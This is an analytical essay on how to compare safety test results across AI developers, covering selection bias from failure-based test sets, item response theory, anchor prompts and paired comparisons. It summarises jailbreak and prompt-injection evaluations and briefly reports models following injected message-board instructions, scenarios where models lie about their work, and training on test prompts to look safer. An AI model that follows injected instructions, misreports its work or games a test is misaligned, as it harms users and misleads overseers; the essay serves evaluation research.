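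The held-out attacker does not correct the bias against older models, because its prompts were also meant to break them. Tests that did not start from Sol's failures provide better evidence of how the models compare. In OpenAI's multi-turn test, the attackers adapt to whichever model they face, and Astra still did better than its predecessors, failing on 0.2% of the severe biology requests. Astra also beat Sol on 1,810 prompt injections from Gray Swan's competitions, with an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts, against Sol's 27.0%. Those attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, so people probably found most of them on models older than either. However, Astra ran with its safeguards on. This threefold difference is much smaller than the 35-fold difference on the high-risk biology jailbreaks. The two tests cover different attacks, but together they suggest that Astra is more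 robust and that the static set exaggerates the difference.

A tester can also select against a model while writing a test. OpenAI "repeatedly revised" a scenario in which an agent finds a message board with instructions to misbehave. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. If OpenAI kept revising the scenario until Sol misbehaved, the final version is as biased against Sol as a test built from Sol's past failures.

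### Replaying one company's failures on another's models

When OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's models in 2025, the bias from choosing hard cases affected a comparison between companies. One of OpenAI's tests measures whether a model keeps to its system message when a user tries to talk it out of it. The test doesn't concern harmful content, but its prompts came from the kind of search that safety testers use. Human testers had found them in conversations with specific OpenAI models. OpenAI then replayed the same user messages to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and both did better than o3, OpenAI's best performer on the test.

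OpenAI called this result "expected", since the examples targeted its own models, and warned that other models might have weaknesses the test didn't cover. The replay probably also weakened the attacks. In the original conversations, a tester could adapt each message to the model's last answer, but in the replay, Claude received later messages that responded to another model's answers. OpenAI still gave the result some weight because the Claude models had also done well at keeping passwords and phrases secret.

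Choosing hard cases does not always visibly skew a comparison. In the same exchange, OpenAI used 13 scenarios that tempt a model to take a forbidden action or lie about its work. It had developed almost all of them against its smaller reasoning models, starting with o3-mini. It ran each scenario 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. This may be because o3-mini was not among the models compared, so none of them faced a test built from its own failures. Or the selection may have skewed the results against OpenAI's models, hiding a real advantage. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

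### What experiments on selection have found

Researchers who test language models on reading and reasoning encountered this problem before safety testers did. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 models and four standard English tests. They used each model in turn as the "adversary". They trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few such questions remained. They then scored all 18 models on the questions that were left.

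Filtering made the tests harder. On one of them, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Filtering also reordered the rankings. Every model's score now fell within a range of about 10 points, just above chance, so a few questions could move a model several places. The model used as the adversary tended to lose the most places. A model usually dropped several places when the filter used the same underlying model, except for the weakest models, which were already ranked too low to drop, and no model rose.

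Phang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in tests that people had written to fool a particular model. On two sets of questions written to fool RoBERTa-Large, most other models did about as well as guessing, and RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse. The researchers had only a few such tests to examine and drew cautious conclusions.

They also found that the stronger the adversary, the more the surviving questions were ones on which human labellers disagreed, based on two tests in which five people had labelled each question. A model can "fail" a question because the official answer is wrong, so choosing questions that models fail collects these along with the hard ones. The equivalent in a safety test is a false alarm, where the grader marks a harmless response as a failure. When real failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, so a developer that built a hard test from every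 marked response without checking could end up with mostly cases where the model did nothing wrong. If the same grader then scored the test, it might well repeat many of its mistakes.

The models of 2021 were small by current standards, but newer work suggests the same. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, has a "hard" subset of 700 out of 6,500 cases. Each came from a question that GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, got wrong in all eight attempts, and each met three other criteria. Nine leading models scored on average only 1.5 points lower on the subset than on the full test, and one scored the same. The researchers call the subset a "model-dependent stress test". Prompts that one weak model reliably fails may be only slightly harder than average for strong models.

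### Failures of strong and weak models

How much selection distorts a ranking depends on how much the models' failures overlap, and this overlap is asymmetric. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measures how often a prompt injection that hijacks one model also hijacks another. Injections that worked on GPT-5, the strongest model, worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, so its failures were roughly a subset of theirs. Injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, worked on the others only 39.1% of the time.

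Dziemian and colleagues found a similar pattern in their competition. Their benchmark contains only 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. These attacks worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. The researchers caution that people could adapt a successful attack from one model to another during the competition, which may have inflated the overlap between models.

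In the two-model example, suppose all 500 of A's failures were also among B's 800. On a test built from A's failures, both models would fail 100% of the time and A's lead would disappear. On a test built from B's failures, A would fail 62.5% of the time and B 100%, which is the right order and ratio. So when failures are nested like this, collecting them from the safest model hides an advantage that collecting them from the weakest would preserve. However, a test built from a weak model's failures may be nearly useless for comparing several strong models. Qwen's attacks would give Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 failure rates of 0% and 1%, which are little help in measuring the difference between them.

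One can also estimate how selection affected the results of a real panel. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, across 41 scenarios. In the rerun, Opus 4.5 failed against 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks, or about 67. At least half of the 44 attacks that had already beaten it worked again, so fewer than 2% of the attacks produced at least 22 of its failures, or about a third. Without those 44 attacks, its failure rate would be at most about 1.7%.

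The same kind of arithmetic can show that a difference is real. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the attacks, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed 16%. The comparison is unfair to the older model because the competition's participants had attacked it but not the newer one. But at most 369 of the attacks (nine for each of 41 scenarios) could have come from attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it failed all of them, removing them would lower its rate to about 36%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the remaining attacks would be at most about 19%. Selection might account for some of the gap, but the newer model was clearly more robust to these attacks.

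The panel did change some positions in the ranking. In the competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time, by far the highest rate for any model. But in the rerun it did better than Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, which failed 53% and 51% of the time. The limit of nine attacks per scenario may have helped Gemini, because the more often a model failed, the smaller the share of its failures the benchmark kept. The two rates also measure different things, since the competition rate counts all attempts, including poor ones, and depends on who chose to attack which model.

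### Why developers select hard cases anyway

Despite these problems, selecting hard prompts is useful because easy tests no longer separate good models, and most of their prompts are wasted. In the two-model example, neither model failed on 8,900 of the 10,000 prompts, so those prompts did not help show which model was safer. A random sample of 200 prompts would include about 22 that at least one model failed. If the sample came from the panel's 1,100 prompts instead, all 200 would be informative. Getting that many informative prompts by random sampling would take about 1,800 prompts.

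*DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about legal and administrative rules, justifies its hard subset on the grounds that average scores over thousands of questions can hide meaningful differences and are expensive to compute. Cost matters even more for safety tests in which an agent works through a long task or a person has to read every answer.

Selecting hard cases also helps developers make their models safer. A collection of a model's own failures shows its developer what to work on and can reveal whether an old problem has returned. The results become misleading when readers use them to compare the model with others that never went through the same search. The company that looked hardest for its own failures, and published them, could then perversely appear to have the least safe model.

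### Ways to reduce the distortion

The easiest remedy is to rerun the prompts before scoring. The tester discards the results used to select the prompts and does a new run of every model, including the one that originally failed them. In the example with 1,000 prompts, this changes that model's failure rate from a meaningless 100% to 18%. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model and say that several runs would give more stable results. But a rerun corrects only for luck in the first run. If A repeated 60% of its failures and B still failed 40% of the same prompts, A would still look worse, although it is the safer model.

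Fresh prompts remove more of the distortion. The tester uses the failures to learn what kind of request causes trouble, then writes or samples new requests of that kind without first checking whether any model fails them. If the tester in the regression example could recognise the harder half and draw new prompts from it, the model would fail 20% of them, which would be an unbiased estimate for prompts of that kind. The choice of topic can still bias the comparison against a company's own model if the company writes new prompts only about that model's weak subjects.

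*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compares the two approaches for AI graders that choose the better of two answers. One hard set contains the 245 items, out of 2,092, on which at least one of seven graders made a mistake. The paper describes this set as biased by construction towards what is difficult for those graders. The other set contains the 139 usable items produced when a language model altered existing ones, adding a small flaw to the better answer and some correct statements to the worse one. Items involving invented facts made up 62% of the first set and 28% of the second, so selecting by failure had also changed the mix of topics. Prompts designed to be hard may turn out not to be, as happened with Anthropic's "higher-difficulty" set.

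Another option is to choose the hard cases using models that won't be ranked. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which tests factual accuracy, filtered its questions with open-weight models so that the proprietary models on the leaderboard would have no part in the selection. This works best if the open models are strong, because strong models often pass the cases that weak models fail. An open model from one of the ranked companies could also share weaknesses with that company's proprietary models, as the 2021 experiments suggest.

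For jailbreaks and prompt injections, the equivalent is a held-out attacker. OpenAI keeps its held-out attacker out of the training data, which protects against a model that has only learned the test. For a fair comparison of two models, the attacker should also have developed its methods against neither model, or have spent equal effort on both. Publishing the held-out half separately would let readers see the result directly instead of working out its limits.

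A panel needs balance between developers as well as between models. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests this on 100-question subsets of ordinary benchmarks. On a set of school mathematics problems, questions chosen with only Qwen3 models spread the scores out more than questions chosen with models from several families, but were worse at preserving the order of the models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.733 for the Qwen3 selection and 1.000 for the mixed selection.

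Equal quotas are hard to fill when some models rarely fail. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) sought 50 questions per model for each of three sensitive attributes. Some models showed so little bias that the search ended before reaching 50, and for race the paper filled the gap with questions that had elicited bias from a small Qwen model. This is a reasonable way to complete a test set, but it puts Qwen at a disadvantage on the race questions. Keeping every question from a common pool that any model fails avoids this problem, but the weakest models' failures then dominate the test.

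Testers can also check for this distortion afterwards. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, used models from five families to filter its conversations. It then compared a model used in the filtering with others from the same family that were not. The comparison was meant to detect an unfair advantage, but it would also reveal an unfair disadvantage. Comparing whole families is less informative. Claude and GPT were among the families used for filtering, and they still scored well.

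Two companies can recover the right ranking from two biased tests by exchanging the prompts their models failed. In the original example, B fails 40% of A's failures, and A fails 25% of B's. Dividing 40% by 25% gives 1.6, which is the ratio of B's failure rate to A's on the full pool. The ratios match because both percentages count the same 200 shared failures, divided by A's 500 failures in one case and B's 800 in the other. The method also works on average when failures are partly random, as long as each model gets a new run on the other's failures. But both companies have to start from the same pool of prompts and keep all their failures or a random sample of them. With separate private pools, the ratio would again depend on whose prompts were harder.

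Finally, the tester should fix the selection rule before seeing how the ranked models do. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) showed that small changes of wording that preserve a question's meaning can lower one model's score while barely affecting others, and that this can change the order of models on a well-known knowledge test. Someone who could choose among wordings or subsets after seeing the results could therefore favour almost any model, deliberately or not. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026), which proposes a way to shorten benchmarks, warns that its own method could be misused this way and advises test makers to settle and publish every setting before they evaluate any model.

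## Placing different tests on one scale

Two companies that exchange the prompts their models failed can rank those models correctly only if they started from the same pool of prompts. In practice each company has its own private prompts, so anyone comparing their models has to estimate how hard each test is. Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates each prompt's difficulty and each model's safety together. It can place two different tests on one scale if something connects them.

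The theory comes from clinical psychology and school exams. Two students can get the same mark on different exams even though one exam was much harder, so examiners have to allow for the difficulty of the questions. In a safety test, the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

### How the model works

Most of the safety studies below use the two-parameter model, which describes each prompt with two numbers, a and b:

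P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

- P(safe) is the probability that a particular model responds safely to a particular prompt.
- θ (theta) is the model's safety. A higher value means a safer model.
- b is the prompt's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. A model whose θ equals b responds safely half the time.
- a is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

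If a is 1, a model whose θ is one unit above a prompt's difficulty passes it 73% of the time. The pass rate is 88% at two units above and 27% at one unit below. If a is 2, the pass rate is already 88% at one unit above, so the result is stronger evidence of whether the model's θ is above or below the prompt's difficulty.

A computer estimates θ, a and b, which nobody observes directly, by searching for the values that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. Prompts that many models fail get a high b, and models that pass those prompts get a high θ.

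Two models can then get comparable estimates from different prompts. If a is 1 for every prompt and each model passes half of its own set, a model tested on prompts with b = 2 has a θ of 2, and one tested on prompts with b = 0 has a θ of 0. The first model would pass 88% of the second one's prompts. This calculation requires both sets of difficulties to be measured on the same scale.

An estimate of θ gives more weight to prompts with high discrimination, so it is not just a rescaled pass rate. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different estimates if they miss different questions. This weighting may not be what readers want in a safety test, because a prompt can discriminate poorly, and so count for little, even if a bad answer to it could do great harm.

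### Why two separate tests can't be linked

Suppose company A's model passes 80% of A's own test and company B's model passes 95% of B's, so their published failure rates are 20% and 5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every prompt has a = 1 and that all prompts within each test are equally difficult. Solving the formula for θ − b then gives the natural logarithm of the odds of passing, which is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 for A and ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 for B.

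That gives two equations with four unknowns, the safety of each model and the difficulty of each test. The models could be equally safe, with A's test about 1.56 units harder, or the tests could be equally hard, with B's model about 1.56 units safer. A's model could even be far safer than B's if A's test were harder still. All three explanations fit the results perfectly, and adding more prompts of the same kind to each test would not help to choose between them.

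Two tests can be placed on one scale if they share anchor prompts, which every model answers, or if some models take both tests. Otherwise, the comparison needs a further assumption, such as that both companies drew their prompts at random from the same source. Assuming that the tests in different companies' system cards are equally difficult would take for granted what readers most need to find out.

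### A worked example with anchors

Suppose both companies also run the same set of anchor prompts, and A's model passes 90% of them while B's passes 85%. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so we can set the anchors' difficulty to 0.

1. The anchors give the safety of each model. For A, θ = ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20, and for B, θ = ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73.
2. Subtracting each model's result on its own test gives the difficulty of that test. A's is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, and B's is 1.73 − 2.94 = −1.21. A's test is therefore about two units harder than B's.
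3. The formula then predicts the results that nobody has measured. A's model would pass σ(2.20 + 1.21), or about 97%, of B's test. B's would pass σ(1.73 − 0.81), or about 72%, of A's.

| Prompts | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 90% | 85% |
| A's test | 80% | About 72% (predicted) |
| B's test | About 97% (predicted) | 95% |

A published a failure rate four times B's, yet A's model comes out safer on all three sets. On the anchors, its odds of passing are about 1.6 times those of B's model, and the calculation assumes that this ratio holds everywhere.

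The predicted percentages are sensitive to that assumption. If the prompts in A's test discriminated twice as sharply as the anchors, B's model would pass 61% of them, and if they discriminated half as sharply, it would pass 76%. We can't tell from the results which is right, because only one model has taken A's test. Difficulty may also vary within a test. In the extreme case, every model would pass the same 80% of A's prompts and fail the rest, so B's model would also score 80%. B's model doesn't overtake A's in any of these cases, so the ranking is less sensitive to these assumptions than the percentages are.

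Which model ranks as safer depends on the anchors. If they suited B's model badly, and it would have passed 92% of a neutral set, the same steps would predict that it passes about 84% of A's test and is the safer of the two. The ranking could also be due to chance. With 100 anchors, the margin of error on the anchor results alone would allow B's pass rate on A's test to be between 52% and 86%. With 1,000 anchors, the range narrows to between 66% and 77%, which is entirely below A's 80%.

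Companies can also link their tests through a shared model, without exchanging prompts. Suppose each company runs the same downloadable model on its own private test, and that model passes 67% of A's prompts and 94% of B's. The difference in difficulty again comes to about two units, and the predictions for A and B barely change. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links separate parts of a benchmark in this way. According to the paper, the method suits language models particularly well because a model can answer every question, whereas few people could take every test. But a link that rests on a single shared model is affected by that model's peculiarities. A model trained on the outputs of A's models might find A's test unusually hard or easy.

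### A precedent from capability tests

The research group Epoch AI has linked tests of what models can do, as opposed to how safely they behave. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treated each benchmark much as item response theory treats a prompt. A model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

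The slope α reflects how widely the tasks in the benchmark vary in difficulty. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. That was enough because many models had scores on several of the same benchmarks. They dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying every C and D by a positive number and dividing every slope by it. The researchers set the zero and the unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted model explained 81% of the variation on average. Some of its errors were shared by models from the same company. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark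 and worse than predicted on one that involved images.

Applying this to safety is harder, mainly because the results don't overlap. In Epoch AI's data, the average model had about seven scores, mostly on benchmarks that anyone could run. OpenAI's challenging prompts and Anthropic's harmful requests each have results only from the company's own models. No fitting method can place the two tests on one scale without anchors or shared models.

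The system being scored is also less stable. With a = 1, Claude Fable 5.1's failure rates of 5.33% on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai are about 2.5 units apart, which is more than the gap between the two tests in the worked example. Each configuration and each attempt budget would need its own θ. Unlike a fixed prompt, an attacker who adapts to each model can't have a fixed difficulty.

Finally, Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model's capability. They accept that this is a simplification, but it works tolerably well because models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. Scores on safety tests are not all correlated in this way.

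### Whether safety is one quantity

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of this question, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected responses from 192 models to eight public benchmarks, with a total of 5,255 prompts covering harmful requests, truthfulness and over-refusal. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, giving each AI model up to eight safety estimates. They then examined how many underlying factors would account for the differences between the 134 models with complete results.

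A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They consider it well established that there are at least two factors, but are less certain of the third.

Models that did well on one test of harmful requests, HarmBench, usually did well on another, SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89). But scores on both tests correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on a benchmark that rewards models for answering harmless questions that look harmful. So models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01).

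A single safety ranking of these models therefore depends on the weight given to each benchmark. Five of the eight test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a plain average favours strict models, and a developer could raise its model's rank by making it refuse more requests of every kind. Statistics can't supply better weights. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the over-refusal benchmark before averaging, the combined score became more coherent, and a ranking based on 25 random prompts correlated with the full ranking at 0.82 instead of 0.65. But the reversed score gives a model credit for refusing harmless questions, so it measures strictness, which few people would accept as a definition of safety.

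Separate rankings for each behaviour avoid this problem if each behaviour is one quantity. For refusing harmful requests, the evidence is mixed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran 61 configurations of 16 models on MultiJail, a set of 315 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. By a common rule of thumb, test results can be treated as measuring one quantity if the strongest factor is more than three times as strong as the next. The ratio was 7.37 on MultiJail but only 3.31 on a second dataset, XSafety.

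These results are compatible with those of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, since a test made up of jailbreaks can't show a trade-off with over-refusal. However, some of the prompts were flawed. GPT-5.2, which the researchers used to rate the prompts, rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless. Item response theory can't detect such prompts, and gives them a high b if most models answer them.

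Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analyzed HarmBench results for 81 AI models on 398 prompts. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and scored how well each predicted the hidden results using log-loss, where lower is better. The best one-dimensional model scored 0.322, while a model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258.

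Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, and only partly on its tendency to refuse. When the researchers removed the copyright prompts, separating the other two groups still helped, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293). Linking two companies' tests would therefore be safer if copyright were handled separately. A pooled rate like Anthropic's, which covers 16 policy areas, is poorly suited to linking in its current form.

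### Different prompts for different models

Adaptive testing assumes that models can answer different prompts and still get comparable estimates. The tester starts with a rough guess at a model's θ, picks the most informative prompt for a model at that level, updates the guess and repeats. A prompt's information is a² × P(safe) × (1 − P(safe)), so the most informative prompts have high discrimination (a) and give the model an even chance of passing.

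Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried this on six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They estimated the prompts' difficulty and discrimination from one group of models, then tested ten others. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively selected prompts per model produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all 5,694 prompts, compared with about 0.73 for six random prompts. On the other benchmarks, adaptive selection mostly reduced the number of prompts needed by 80% to 95%, but it didn't help on two of them. Random prompts did just as well on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench they reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while adaptive selection had not reached that level with 3,000.

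These results suggest that the scale works when its assumptions hold, although getting a high correlation across ten models of very mixed quality is easier than ranking two leading models correctly. However, the researchers first needed results from many models on the same prompts, and a company's private test has results only from that company's models.

Spagliardi and colleagues also show that θ can separate models that seem tied. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models had pass rates above 95%, but their θ estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This separation is only partly due to the theory, because failure rates already distinguish such models. Spagliardi and colleagues compare pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9%, for example, which correspond to failure rates of 4.3% and 0.1%, a 43-fold difference.

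They warn that a prompt's difficulty and discrimination hold only for the group of models used to estimate them. If the next generation of models fails for different reasons, the old difficulties may no longer apply.

### Whether difficulty stays the same

An anchor has to be equally hard in every setting that it connects. Translation offers a good test of this, since the same request can be harder to handle safely in one language than in another. Zhang and colleagues extended the two-parameter model to measure the difference:

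P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

As before, θ is the model's general safety. The new term δ is how much that safety changes in a given language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, and γ is how much harder the language makes prompts in general. The remaining difference in difficulty for that particular prompt in that language is τ, which is close to zero for a good anchor.

In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the anchor set were harder than in English, even after allowing for the overall difference in difficulty between the two languages. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although it produced some of the extreme cases. Of the 61 model configurations, 22 failed most often in English. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, which together failed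 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Comparing one company's results in English with another's results in several languages could therefore be misleading in either direction, depending on whose models they are.

To choose anchors, the researchers discarded prompts that nearly all or nearly no responses handled safely, then kept the 40 whose behaviour changed least between languages. They tested this procedure on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had shifted. When half the prompts had shifted, with equal numbers becoming harder and easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors were shifted prompts. When half had shifted and all of those had become harder, the figure was 60%, which is worse than choosing at random, because the procedure treated the shifted prompts as the normal ones.

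This weakness matters for comparing companies because a set built from one company's failures is likely to be shifted in one direction, against that company. Searching such a set for prompts that look stable could make the comparison worse. Taking the anchors from a source that neither company's failures had shaped would be safer.

Discrimination seems to be even less stable than difficulty. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted item response models to the results of over 100 language models on translated tests of mathematics and general knowledge. On the mathematics test, the ranking of questions by difficulty had an average correlation of about 0.5 between pairs of languages, while the ranking by discrimination had one of only about 0.1. The simplest version of the theory, which gives every question the same discrimination, generalized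 best across languages.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination, or how sharply a test item separates one AI model from another, varied about tenfold within each safety benchmark. On all eight benchmarks, a standard statistical test rejected the statistical model that assumes equal discrimination. Letting discrimination vary fits one set of results better, but the simpler model may work better in other settings. An analyst who links two companies' tests could fit both models and trust the ranking only if both give the same one.

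### Prompts that are unusually hard for one developer's models

Even a stable anchor is unfair if it is harder for one company's models than for equally safe models from another. Exam researchers call the same problem differential item functioning, and they check whether a question is harder for one group of students than for equally able students in another. Stewart and colleagues applied this check to 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench.

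They sorted the models into three bands by overall safety, so that they compared only models of similar safety. Within each band, they counted how many models from each company passed a given prompt. They then combined the bands into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(OpenAI passes × Anthropic fails / n) ÷ Σ(OpenAI fails × Anthropic passes / n)

Here n is the number of models in a band, and Σ means the sum over the three bands. A ratio of 1 means that the prompt gives neither company an advantage. If six of eight OpenAI models and one of four Anthropic models in a band passed, the ratio for that band alone would be (6 × 3) / (2 × 1) = 9. To see how large a ratio chance could produce, the researchers simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the company made no difference.

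When Stewart and colleagues matched the models on one overall safety score, 13 of the 398 prompts showed apparent company differences, or 17 by a second method. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright prompts, the number fell to one, or two by the second method. Most of the apparent differences may have come from combining different behaviours in one score. But the narrower matching could also have hidden real differences between the companies, so the researchers don't conclude that there are none.

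Those counts use a strict threshold because 398 tests will produce some large ratios by luck. Under a looser threshold, which each prompt should cross by chance 5% of the time, about 20 prompts should stand out. But 94 did with the single score, and 50 did with the three separate scores. There may therefore be many small differences between companies, each too slight to prove with 32 models. Part of the excess could also be spurious, because models from one company share much of their training and so aren't independent.

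This is fairly encouraging for anchors, because HarmBench is a public test and few of its prompts strongly favour either company. But the check finds only prompts that are unusual compared with the rest of the test. If every prompt were harder for OpenAI's models by the same amount, the method would rate those models as less safe. The check therefore can't rule out bias in a set like OpenAI's challenging prompts, most of which may be biased in the same direction.

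Small differences between companies can still decide close comparisons. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied five capability benchmarks and five families of open models. They re-ranked the models using only the half of each benchmark on which the families differed least. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places. Random halves of the same benchmarks reversed only 11% to 25% of such pairs. No family consistently gained or lost.

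These were tests of knowledge and reasoning, and a one-point gap can mean far more when failures are rare. The general lesson probably still applies, though. A large gap on linked tests should remain when the anchors change, but a small one may not.

A test maker can also check directly whether choosing hard prompts with certain companies' models penalises those companies. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar benchmark, used models from five companies to choose its questions, then repeated the selection without each company in turn to see whether that company's models scored higher. OpenAI's scores changed by −0.014 and Google's by +0.022, both within the noise. The same check would work for a shared set of safety anchors.

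### How many models and anchors a link needs

Exam boards can estimate the difficulty of a question from thousands of students. The largest safety study had only 192 models, and estimates from so few can be unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination (how well a prompt tells models apart) in one half, and measured them again in the other. On HarmBench, those prompts kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination. When the researchers built a mild preference for ordinary values into the estimates, the figure rose to 76%. Without such a correction, the prompts with the highest estimated discrimination often rank there by chance.

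Linking tests also requires many shared models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) estimates that detecting a 10% departure from the expected link between two benchmark versions would take about 23 to 31 systems that had taken both. Its data included six such systems for MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a well-known pair of knowledge tests. The paper recommends choosing the shared systems deliberately, from several model families and across the whole range of scores. No single company has enough current models, so a panel for safety tests would have to include older models and ones from other developers.

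Anchors also have to be hard enough that models sometimes fail them. If two models each pass 99% of the anchors, there are few failures to compare, and each prompt provides only about a twenty-fifth of the information it would if the models passed it half the time. Leading models nearly always refuse ordinary harmful requests, so a very large number of these would be needed to make good anchors. Harder requests work better, as long as nobody picked them from the ones that a compared company's model had failed.

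Placing tests on one scale this way requires results for each prompt, not just an overall failure rate. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such results routinely, partly because they let outsiders check whether individual questions work as intended. A company can list the numbers of the prompts its model failed without publishing the prompts themselves.

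Secrecy matters most for the anchors, because training on them makes a model look safer and also makes its company's own test look harder. In the worked example, suppose A's model passed 90% of the anchors only because it had seen them in training, and would otherwise have passed 80%. Using the 80% figure, A's test would be as hard as the anchors, and B's model would pass 85% of it, clearly more than A's model.

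A suspicious pattern of passes might expose this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a statistic that flags a model if its mix of passes and failures is improbable for its overall level of safety. They used system prompts to make models more cautious on either the whole test or only some of its questions. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, the statistic detected at least 80% of the runs with selective caution, but only 35% of those with uniform caution. A model that had memorised only the anchors might produce similarly uneven results. The researchers did not test models trained to avoid detection, which would probably be harder to catch.

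## Giving every developer's model the same test

If every model answers the same prompts, nobody has to estimate how hard each company's test is. A common test also lets one grader judge all the responses and gives attackers the same number of tries against each model. But it leaves other differences that can still mislead readers:

- Testers may have found the prompts by attacking one company's models, so the prompts target those models' weaknesses.
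- A company usually knows its own models better than a competitor's and has more access to them.
- Settings matter, such as whether a model reasons before it answers.
- One model may run with filters around it and another without.
- The grader applies a single policy, which may match the rules one company trains its models to follow better than another's.
- A company may have trained its model on the test, or on attacks from the same source.

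### Comparing models prompt by prompt

A common test also gives a more precise comparison than two separate tests of the same size. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 harmful prompts, and A fails on 50 (5%) and B fails on 70 (7%). Both models fail on 40 of the prompts.

| | B fails | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A passes | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

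The 960 prompts on which the models did equally well or badly don't help to show which is safer. The comparison depends on the other 40, of which A alone failed 10 and B alone failed 30. If x is the number that only A failed, y the number that only B failed, and n the total, then

difference in failure rates = (y − x) / n

standard error = √(x + y − (y − x)² / n) / n

The difference is 2 percentage points, and its standard error is √(40 − 0.4) / 1,000, or 0.63 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so B's failure rate is between 0.8 and 3.2 points higher than A's.

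Now suppose the same 5% and 7% came from two different sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from the same source. The standard error is then

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000)

which is 1.06 points. The difference could be anything from −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the results would not establish that A is safer. Each model would need about 2,800 prompts to match the precision of the paired test.

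Pairing helps because an unusually hard batch of prompts raises both models' failure rates, and this shared increase largely cancels out when we subtract one rate from the other. It helps most when the models tend to fail the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, they would have only three or four in common, and the paired margin would be no smaller than the unpaired one.

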